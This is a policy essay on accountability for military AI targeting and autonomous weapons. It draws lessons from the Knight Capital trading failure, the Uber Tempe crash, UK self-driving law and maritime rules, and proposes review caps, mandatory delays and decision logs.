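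Hepworth and colleagues also want accountability at the level of the whole military unit. They argue that a chain of human responsibility always exists, which is true in the sense that people built the machine and sent it out. But the clinic example also had a chain of people, and a court might still have found that none of them met the test for a war crime. Mission command preserves accountability best when the limits the commander sets are specific enough for an inquiry to tell whether the machine exceeded them.

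### A minimum of five seconds

When a person must decide during the operation, the armed forces can reserve some of the available time for that decision. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles when the decision is not time-critical. It would exclude defenses against incoming projectiles. Commanders could waive the rule when operations required it, or require a longer delay, for instance where many civilians were present.

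ARI bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not build even a minimal understanding of the situation, and having more than about seven seconds helped them little. ARI sets its upper limit at ten seconds because another group of studies found that delays of about that length in position updates made it significantly harder to identify targets.

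Neither comparison is close. A driver looks directly at the road, while an officer may need to check whether a database is out of date. The position studies show the harm of using old data, but they don't show whether thinking for longer is harmful when the data keeps updating. ARI also cites the Tornado shootdown as a case where less than ten seconds was too short, which is a reason to doubt that five seconds would be enough.

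In ARI's scenario, an intelligence officer on a destroyer sees a 94 percent confidence score for an approaching attack boat, but has no time to ask whether the radio signal behind the score came from the boat in the satellite image. Five seconds would let her read the recommendation and perhaps notice an obvious error, but not call another analyst. In the clinic example, opening the database entry took 40 seconds.

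Five seconds therefore helps people stop an action more than it helps them judge it. If someone like the Truman strike group's lawyer spots a friendly track before a launch, a few seconds may still be enough to shout a warning. But this works only if someone is looking at the screen and the person who must stop the launch has a working button and permission to press it.

The exclusion for incoming weapons creates a more serious problem. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case and the Gettysburg's crew both thought they were firing at missiles, so the misidentification that caused each shootdown would also have exempted it from the five-second rule. The exclusion is still necessary, because a missile at 1,000 meters per second covers 5 km in five seconds. A narrower exclusion could depend on measured speed, as in the ship's directive, rather than on the track's label.

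For planned strikes, waiting five seconds usually does little harm. A vehicle driving at 60 km/h would move about 83 meters in that time, which could take it next to a house, but the operator can look again before firing. The danger is that armed forces come to treat the five-second minimum as a sufficient review. At five seconds each, one person could approve all 1,000 targets of the first day of the Iran war in 83 minutes without breaking the rule.

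### Caps on reviews and mandatory stops

A cap on the number of cases per reviewer would close that loophole. The cap should be based on how long the necessary checks take. If they take ten minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for seven hours of a shift, the cap is 42 cases. The first day's 1,000 targets would then need 24 reviewers. Eight reviewers could handle 336 a day, which is close to the campaign's later average of about 340, so on most days the cap would have required only a small staff for each stage of review.

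The cap should count every case a reviewer opens, including rejections, because careful rejections also take time. It restores reviewers' time to judge and gives investigators a simple number to check. It would not have saved the school in Minab unless reviewers had used their ten minutes to look at a recent image. It also doesn't help when a target is about to leave. A commander could keep two of the eight reviewers free for urgent cases, or sign a waiver when the limit is reached, which would record who decided that speed was worth the extra risk.

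*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes mandatory human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds", meaning that a machine must stop for a human decision when a situation becomes more serious. The paper also calls for systems to explain their outputs and keep logs. It does not define the thresholds, so each armed force would have to choose its own. A force might require the machine to stop before it attacks outside its original area, carries out a strike that could harm more civilians than planned, or fires on a second contact.

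If the Gettysburg had been required to stop after its first launch and call the carrier before the second, the call might have revealed the mistake. In a real attack by several missiles, however, the same delay could allow a missile to sink the ship. Annett and Giordano recommend more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short, but air defense is often both risky and urgent. Their principle does not settle that case, so the captain would have to decide. One reasonable rule would require the call only while friendly aircraft are due back and no missile has been confirmed.

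Pentagon leaders are more concerned that approvals take too long. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the supply of defenses against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum does not change the rules for using these defenses in operations. The concern about delay is legitimate, since a base without defenses can lose people while officials review paperwork. But busy officials have a reason to approve requests if refusing them takes more effort. Asking for a short signed explanation for either decision would remove that bias.

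### Who commands a ship with nobody aboard?

A warship's commanding officer is normally aboard, so investigators know whom to question first. Crewless vessels have no commanding officer aboard. In late 2023, the US Navy sent four prototypes, Ranger, Mariner, Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk, across the Pacific. Operators controlled them from a center in Port Hueneme, California, and at times from another Navy ship. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), in *The Warship's Remote Operator*, report that Ranger and Mariner still carried civilian crews, with orders to observe and not to interfere "unless absolutely necessary."

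These arrangements affect what the vessel may lawfully do. Under the law of the sea, a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, bears their markings, and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. According to the US Navy's legal handbook, neither the commander nor the crew has to be aboard. But if a civilian captain is in charge, the vessel may count as an auxiliary, which can carry fuel and supplies for the fleet but may not attack. News reports also described a large red button on board that stops the vessel and gives the civilian captain manual control within seconds. Cheema and Sarandinaki, both Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, note that such a button makes it harder to argue that the distant officer is fully in command.

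They conclude that the remote commander is responsible, however indirect that person's control may be. This gives an inquiry someone to question, but it could also create a moral crumple zone if the commander had no means of preventing the accident. Their reason is that people designed the vessel, set its limits and launched it. Those may be several different people, so the argument shows that humans are responsible but not that the remote commander is the right one to blame.

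Suppose a destroyer's captain orders a crewless vessel to follow a suspicious ship at close range. An operator in California supervises the vessel, and a contractor has just replaced its radar but aligned it badly. The vessel hits a fishing boat. The contractor should answer for the radar, the operator for how well he or she watched the vessel, and the captain for ordering the close approach. But someone also had to decide that the vessel was fit to sail and that these three people knew enough about one another's work. That person is the vessel's commanding officer, as navy regulations use the term, and the Navy should name him or her before departure.

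Passing control from shore to ship could follow the ordinary handover between watches. The operator in California would report faults and unfinished orders, and the operator on the destroyer would take over only after accepting them aloud. If the connection failed during the handover, the first operator would remain responsible until the second confirmed. A civilian aboard with a stop button should have written authority to press it for safety reasons, much as an officer of the deck must decline a dangerous order. Instructions not to interfere encourage that person to wait too long.

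A single commander may also have too many vessels to supervise. An international working group on civilian shipping has accepted that one master may be responsible for several crewless ships. Someone in charge of ten can give each an average of six minutes an hour. The group also wanted the master to be able to intervene at all times, but that is impossible while a vessel is out of contact. The commander can then exercise judgment only through an order written in advance, and the vessel needs a safe default, such as stopping its weapons and heading for an agreed point.

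The Navy created Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One in San Diego in 2022 to operate its prototypes and work out how the fleet could use them. A permanent division helps accountability because it trains operators, tracks faults and can tell investigators who was on duty. Having a division does not by itself determine who commands a vessel lent to a destroyer.

The chain of command may soon become longer. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported plans for a new combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, add that each service will set up its own component of the command. Unless the Navy's orders name one commander for each vessel, an inquiry may have to decide whether the division, the fleet or the new command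 was responsible.

### Human oversight in software purchases

Many of these remedies depend on features that the armed forces must request when they buy a system, such as a stop button or a screen that shows the age of data. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined whether the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software prompts officials to request them. The study took an imaginary AI targeting program through the planning stage and checked whether the rules gave clear instructions on five subjects. Only testing received the top rating, while the rules on data, cybersecurity, maintenance and human oversight gave partial guidance.

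The procedure has no dedicated document for human oversight and no fixed review before development begins to confirm that people can override the system. The Pentagon's separate principles on responsible AI cover accountability and human control, but each program office has to find them and decide how to apply them. Lugo and Davis compared the targeting program with ordinary flight-planning software, for which the existing documents were sufficient. An operator can check a planned route against known fuel, weight and weather, but has no similarly simple way to check a targeting recommendation.

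One analyst assigned all the study's ratings, and the program was imaginary, so the results show what officials must write down but not what real programs do. A careful office may already plan for human oversight without being required to. Still, the gap is consistent with the confusion in Maven over who was supposed to check the age of the data. A short oversight document could have listed what the software did not check, who had to check it instead and how long that would take. Commanders could also use that time estimate as a basis for the cap on reviews.

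### The Geneva talks

Armed forces can adopt all of these measures by themselves, but they may hesitate if their rivals do not adopt them too. ARI admits that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons fired at machine speed. International rules could reduce this fear. The main forum for such rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

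The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts had agreed on elements of a possible text before the conference.

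Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations before the conference but failed to win consensus.

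Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. The ship's directive could probably satisfy such rules, since it covers only fast missiles in a small area for four hours.

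The mandate gives countries a reason to keep working on a text, but it creates no new duties before 2028 and may create none afterward. The same consensus rule will apply when the experts report, so the countries that blocked a binding mandate this year can block one again. Even a strong agreement might not have covered the strike in Minab, because the talks concern weapons that choose their own targets, and the missiles that hit the school were fired from a target list that people had approved.

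## How have markets, road traffic and shipping assigned accountability for machine decisions?

Governments have no binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but civilian regulators have years of experience with machines that act faster than people can follow. Trading software can buy and sell more than a thousand times a second, driverless taxis carry passengers, and a cargo ship's captain may soon work from an office on land. Because nobody can approve each action these machines take, regulators have given named companies and officers duties to carry out before the machines act, with penalties for neglecting them.

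### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a software error at the American brokerage Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of unwanted trading and a loss of more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, traces the error to choices Knight had made up to nine years earlier.

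Knight's order router split each large customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending small orders once the large order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

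In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. When trading began on August 1, the switch started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, which led to four million trades.

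Knight had some warning. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them run Power Peg too.

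One person spending a second on each of the four million trades would have needed 46 days without a break, so approving them individually was impossible. But 45 minutes was long enough to disconnect the router. Knight had no procedure for when to do that, and its engineers tried to repair the software while it kept trading.

An automatic limit would have stopped the router much sooner. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more in shares than it wanted and sold about $3.15 billion more. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. At that rate, a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds, when the positions were 1.5 percent of their final size.

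### Limits set before the market opens

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain controls that limit the risks of that access. Some brokers had been letting customers trade under the broker's identification without adequate checks. According to DFIN (2026), a financial software company, the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot leave them to the customer placing the orders.

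The controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. Knight's main monitoring tool could not block such orders. It displayed positions only after the trades had happened, gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. Its figures also arrived late on a busy morning.

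A broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, though it accepted that the wording was accidental and that he believed he was certifying the controls themselves. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him, and none of the nine had discovered that no control could stop the router.

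The signatures were ineffective because the reviews behind them were too narrow. Knight's compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight corrected that desk's system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

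Knight paid a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the firm had already lost. The order names only the company, so neither the chief executive nor the technician received a penalty under it. The certificate showed whom to question but did not lead to a personal sanction.

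The SEC's task was still much easier than a war-crimes prosecutor's. It had to show that the controls were not "reasonably designed", but not that anyone had foreseen the error. Even its finding that Knight broke the rule "willfully" meant only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. An inquiry into a mistaken strike could apply a similar test to the officers who approved a system's safeguards.

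The Knight case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule was still in force in July 2025, when the SEC sought to extend the related record-keeping requirements (PolicyRisk, *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping*, 2025). According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC estimates that the requirements take each of 500 brokers about 160 hours a year, plus spending on hardware and software. The total cost to the industry is about $46 million a year, a tenth of what Knight lost in one morning.

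### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to supervise the software. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

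| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
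| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

In Tempe, the car's sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It changed her classification often and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not calculate that she was steadily crossing the road. On the Vincennes, by contrast, a wrong label had stayed on a track for too long. Uber's software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

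The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back its braking for one second without warning Vasquez. Uber had designed this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely. Braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gently. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

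Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing center, reproduced the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

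If Vasquez had been watching the road, she would have had more time to react than the software left her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She had been looking down toward the center console for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her phone was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

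An earlier warning, 1.2 seconds before impact, might have let an alert driver slow down or swerve but not stop, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking. Uber's design therefore depended on Vasquez noticing a pedestrian without help from the software.

Uber had made it less likely that she would. Five months before the crash, it removed the second employee who had ridden in each car, and its supervisors rarely watched the video of the drivers. It had also rewarded Vasquez for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and the company's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. This experience gave her little reason to keep checking.

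### One conviction

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charges. It reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state.

Sheila Polk, a prosecutor in a neighboring county, decided not to charge Uber. She had taken the case because the local office had worked with the company. Polk (2019) wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence against the company was weak or Arizona law did not cover what it had done.

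The NTSB identified Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. This ranking should not count as a verdict, because the agency does not assign blame and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Vasquez is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than the Patriot director, because she had a clear duty, a brake pedal and a few seconds to use it. But the people who removed the second employee and chose the braking delay had months to consider the consequences. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car, installed cameras that detected when a driver looked away, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber could have taken at least the first two steps before Herzberg died.

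### Britain's licensed companies and protected users

Britain has passed a law that separates the responsibility of the person in the driver's seat from that of the company behind the software. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. It must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. Uber's test car would not have qualified because its design relied on a supervisor, so the act would not have protected Vasquez.

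Each authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, responsible for keeping the vehicle up to this standard. The entity must have a good reputation, enough money and the necessary competence. Its name appears in a public register, so victims and police can identify it. The government can demand information from the entity and suspend the authorization on suspicion that the vehicle has broken a traffic rule. The act also makes it a crime for the entity to withhold safety information from the government or give it false safety information, and the offense is more serious if someone dies.

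If a vehicle is allowed to travel without anyone ready to drive, as a robotic taxi is, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. The software's developer and the taxi company can therefore have different duties. Investigators would begin with the developer if a taxi failed to recognize a red light, but with the operator if it blocked a fire engine for an hour because nobody responded to its alert.

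A person who sits at the controls while the vehicle drives itself is a "user-in-charge". This person is not criminally liable for the way the vehicle drives, so they commit no offense if the software speeds. The immunity does not cover the user's own condition, such as being drunk. It can also end after a "transition demand", which requires the user to take over within a set period. The act does not specify the length of that period.

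| What happens | Position of the user |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light before it issues any demand | Immune |
| The car hits another six seconds after the demand | Immune |
| The user ignores the demand, and the car hits another after 15 seconds | Judged as a driver who behaved in the same way |
| The same, but the car caused the crash by failing to handle the lack of response safely | Immune |
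| The user tampered with the car so that it would drive itself on an unauthorized road | No immunity |

When a vehicle alerts its user to take over, the user must have enough time to prepare and take control. The vehicle must keep driving safely until that time ends, and must deal safely with a user who never responds. The developer therefore cannot escape accountability by sounding an alarm and handing control to a human when it is too late to act, as Uber's software did 0.2 seconds before impact.

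Proof is the weak point of this immunity. Users who claim it in a criminal court must show that the self-driving feature was on and that any transition period had not ended, and the best evidence will often be data that the vehicle's recorder stores and the company holds. But for a failure to handle a missing response, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires users only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

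An earlier law, from 2018, makes insurers responsible for compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. Victims can therefore be paid without waiting for a criminal trial or for the insurer and the developer to resolve any dispute about the software.

None of this has been tested on a large scale yet. Parliament passed the act in 2024, but its central provisions depend on further regulations, and the government aims to implement them in 2027, according to a summary that Carrilho updated in September 2026.

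### Tickets and juries in the United States

American states regulate driverless cars separately, and for years California's police had no way to ticket one. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to cite. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law that took effect in July 2026, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead.

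The company must pass the notice to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits for driverless cars and can restrict or suspend them. The notice carries no fine, and a fixed fine would mean little to a company with thousands of cars. But a series of notices can reveal a fault that every car shares. In October 2023 the department suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about six meters and the department accused the company of withholding video of the incident. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later.

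Juries can hold a company liable even when prosecutors don't charge it. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

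This is one of the largest American verdicts over an automated driving feature, and its facts are close to those in Tempe, since both drivers looked away from the road while software controlled the car. The outcomes differed partly because a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can find a driver mostly at fault and still make the manufacturer pay. Dividing fault by percentage suits accidents with many contributors, but no measurement could show that Tesla's share was 33 percent instead of 25 or 40.

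### A lookout by sight and hearing

Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". A crew that has radar must therefore use it properly, but must also keep watch by sight and hearing. Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on "scanty radar information", such as a watch officer's decision from two radar echoes that another ship will pass safely, though this rule would have applied poorly to missile defense.

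Rule 8 of the regulations requires a ship to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation, a duty with no equivalent in most discussions of autonomous weapons. A captain who keeps going at full speed and then pleads a lack of time has therefore already broken a rule. Suppose two ships six nautical miles apart approach each other head-on at 15 knots each. They will meet in 12 minutes, or in about 18 minutes if one of them slows to 5 knots, ignoring the time it takes to slow down.

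The words "by sight and hearing" are harder to apply to a crewless ship. If a person ashore watches live camera images and listens through microphones, a human still keeps the lookout, though a poor connection may blur or delay the picture. If software alone examines the images, nobody sees or hears anything unless the software raises an alarm. Infrared cameras can detect a small boat at night that a sailor would miss, so requiring human eyesight could make some ships less safe. But the regulations also require a full appraisal of the risk of collision, and it is uncertain whether a court would accept one made by software.

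To settle such questions, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has drafted a code for autonomous cargo ships. It planned a voluntary version for May 2026 and a binding one by mid-2030, which would take effect in January 2032. Until then, the collision regulations and each country's own rules continue to apply.

The IMO's working group on the code decided that every ship, however automated, must have a human master, the civilian equivalent of a commanding officer. The master may work at a remote operations center and be in charge of more than one ship. Several centers may take turns controlling a ship during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, as with a naval watch.

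Remote control also separates people who used to be in the same place. A ship might fly the flag of Panama while its master sits in Norway and a software company in Singapore updates its navigation system. After a collision off Spain, investigators would need help from several governments to question everyone. They would know from the master's title to approach the master first, but the master could explain the software's choice only if the company had supplied the necessary information.

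### What armed forces could adopt

Knight's experience is most useful for designing limits on targeting. An armed force that caps the number of targets per reviewer could build the cap into the software, so that no further targets appear until someone authorizes them. A cap that exists only in a written order would resemble Knight's $2 million limit, which could not stop trades. A maximum number of interceptors set only in a ship's directive would have the same weakness.

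A senior officer could also sign an annual certificate for each targeting system. It should describe a control that an inspector can test. "The system blocks any target whose newest image is more than 90 days old" would be much better than saying the command has processes for keeping data up to date. Before the officer signs, staff could test that control with an outdated record.

Uber's experience also suggests that safeguards should be tested together. Uber had a reason for each decision. The delay reduced false alarms, disabling Volvo's brakes avoided interference, and a new tablet made the second employee seem unnecessary. Together, these decisions left one person as the only protection. A military reviewer who examined only the latest change to a system could similarly miss the combined effect of successive changes.

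The British exchange of immunity for responsibility could work for junior operators. An officer who followed the review procedure and could not have discovered an error would not be disciplined, while a named program office would answer for the system's condition. Operators might then report mistakes more openly. The protection would have to end if the officer ignored a clear warning or skipped a required check, much as a British user's immunity can end after a transition demand.

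The maritime duty to slow down would suit planned strikes. If the staff cannot check a target properly at the current pace, the commander would have to slow down or show that delay would lead to deaths. Lack of time would then be a reason to examine the commander's planning rather than an excuse.

### Adversaries, secrecy and the missing regulator

Military commanders cannot always stop a system safely. A broker that disconnects its router loses some business, and a driverless car can usually pull over, but a ship that switches off its defenses during an attack may sink. Enemies can also exploit the system's known limits. An enemy that learns the minimum missile speed that triggers a ship's automatic fire may send slower missiles, though these would give the crew more time to judge them. An enemy could also create false tracks to use up the interceptors the system is permitted to fire. Traders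 try to deceive one another's software too, but a market regulator can identify and punish them.

Regulators also know more about how well people drive than anyone knows about how well people choose military targets. Insurers and police record car crashes, so officials can compare software with careful human drivers. Armed forces have no similar figures for how often people choose the wrong target, and many mistakes are discovered only if journalists or aid groups reach the site. It would therefore be hard to justify licensing targeting software on the grounds that it is "as good as a human".

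Secrecy further weakens outside scrutiny. The SEC published the history of Knight's software in enough detail for competitors to learn from it. By contrast, the US Navy withheld the punishments after the Gettysburg shootdown, and the Pentagon has not released its report on Minab. Some secrecy is necessary, because a full description of a radar fault could help an enemy. But inspectors with security clearances could examine the fault, and an armed force could publicly name those who failed to correct it without explaining how to exploit it.

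Legal immunity has a different purpose in road traffic than in combat. Britain protects the user of a self-driving car because a licensed company takes over the responsibility and an insurer can pay the victim. American law protects the government, and often its contractors, from claims over combat without requiring anyone else to accept liability. The Florida jury could examine Autopilot's design and make Tesla pay, but the relatives of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 could not get a court to examine the design of Aegis.

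Perhaps the most important difference is that no outside body licenses the armed forces' weapons. The SEC is independent of the brokers it supervises, and California's regulator could take Cruise's cars off the road without the company's consent. The Pentagon's senior reviewers of autonomous weapons work for the same department that wants to use them, and commanders can deploy targeting software like Maven without even that review.

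An independent regulator inside a defense ministry is possible, though. Britain created its Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after a fire aboard a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people on it. A public review had blamed failures in how the ministry and its contractors assessed the aircraft's safety. The authority sets and enforces rules on whether military aircraft are safe to fly, but not on how crews choose targets. A similar office for targeting software could refuse to approve a system that did not show the age of its data. It would need inspectors with security clearances, its own budget and a head whom operational commanders could not dismiss.

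## What records and investigations would show who was at fault?

After a strike, investigators have to find out what a particular officer saw that day, even if a regulator requires targeting screens to show the age of their data. In the hypothetical clinic strike, a list of names and clicks would show only who approved the building and when. The recommendation also depended on a database entry, a version of the software and a colleague's order, so a useful record has to include those too.

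### A sample entry

The table shows a fuller record of the same approval, with some details added to the earlier example.

| Item | Sample entry | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Live from a drone, 2 seconds old | The images were current |
| Phone signal | 6 minutes old, accurate to 150 meters | The phone may have been in another building |
| Database entry | "Weapons store", 14 months old, with the analyst's name | The label was old, and whom to ask about it |
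| Track history | Men with crates in view since 13:51, with a three-minute gap | The software may have confused two groups of men |
| Software | Version 4.2, in use for three days | Which version to test |
| Recommendation | Approve; 91 percent chance of a valid target | The software favored the strike |
| Alternative | Defer to the slower review, ranked second | The officer had another option |
| Screen | Saved image with the video, the label and "91%", but no dates | The officer could not see the label's age |
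| Time on screen | 14:02:10 to 14:02:30; database entry not opened | The officer had the case for 20 seconds |
| Decision | Approval by a named officer under a named colonel's time limit | Whom to question, and who set the pace |

A saved copy of the image the user saw matters because users often see less than the system holds. Holland Michel recalls drone strikes that hit civilians because the cameras were not sharp enough for operators to tell that the figures were not soldiers. An investigator who later watches a clearer copy of the video may wrongly conclude that the operator was careless.

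Investigators can also repeat the calculation with the same inputs and software version. If they remove the old database entry, the calculated chance of a valid target falls from 91 percent to 40 percent, which shows that the entry produced the recommendation.

Such records need little storage. Twenty seconds of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 12.5 megabytes, so the clips behind 1,000 approvals would fit on an ordinary memory card. A full day of video from one drone would take up 54 gigabytes. An armed force could keep the footage behind each decision and delete the rest after allowing time for reports of civilian deaths, which can take months to arrive.

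The entry still cannot show whether the officer was looking at the screen or what the officer believed. A camera like those Uber installed after the Tempe crash would record where the officer looked, but not what the officer understood. Investigators would need messages and testimony to learn whether someone had mentioned the clinic over lunch, or whether the colonel knew that the screen hid the dates. The answers could decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

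A log that began with the officer's case would also draw attention to the most junior person involved. Filler describes "moral car washing", in which senior leaders claim they knew or controlled too little to be responsible and leave the blame with people below them. The log therefore needs a separate entry for the colonel's time limit, with the date, the reasons and any objections from the staff.

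### The Pentagon's answer about Iraq

One night in February 2024, US forces carried out 85 strikes on Iran-backed groups in Iraq and Syria. One missile destroyed a car in al-Qaim, Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had gone outside after hearing a noise. The military later acknowledged that he had probably died in the strike and sent his family a condolence letter, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a Russian-language report from Latvia.

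The case appears to be the source of a widely repeated claim that the Pentagon cannot tell when it has used AI. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article calling for binding rules, states that the Pentagon found it "not possible to determine" whether AI played a part in strikes that killed Iraqi civilians in 2024. Press.lv, crediting an investigation by human-rights advocates, makes a narrower claim, that the military could not say for certain whether it had used AI in the strike that killed al-Rawi. The narrower version is safer to rely on because neither article names the official who gave the answer or quotes the full reply.

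Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, had already told Bloomberg News in February 2024 that Maven's image recognition helped to find that night's targets. Both statements can be true if nobody recorded which of the 85 targets the software had suggested. One line in a log would have answered the question, but the military may also have had such a record and not searched it or not wanted to disclose it.

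A log should also show which steps the software performed, not only that AI was used. Software might find a truck in a satellite image, rank it among other targets or choose the aircraft to attack it, and each use could introduce a different error.

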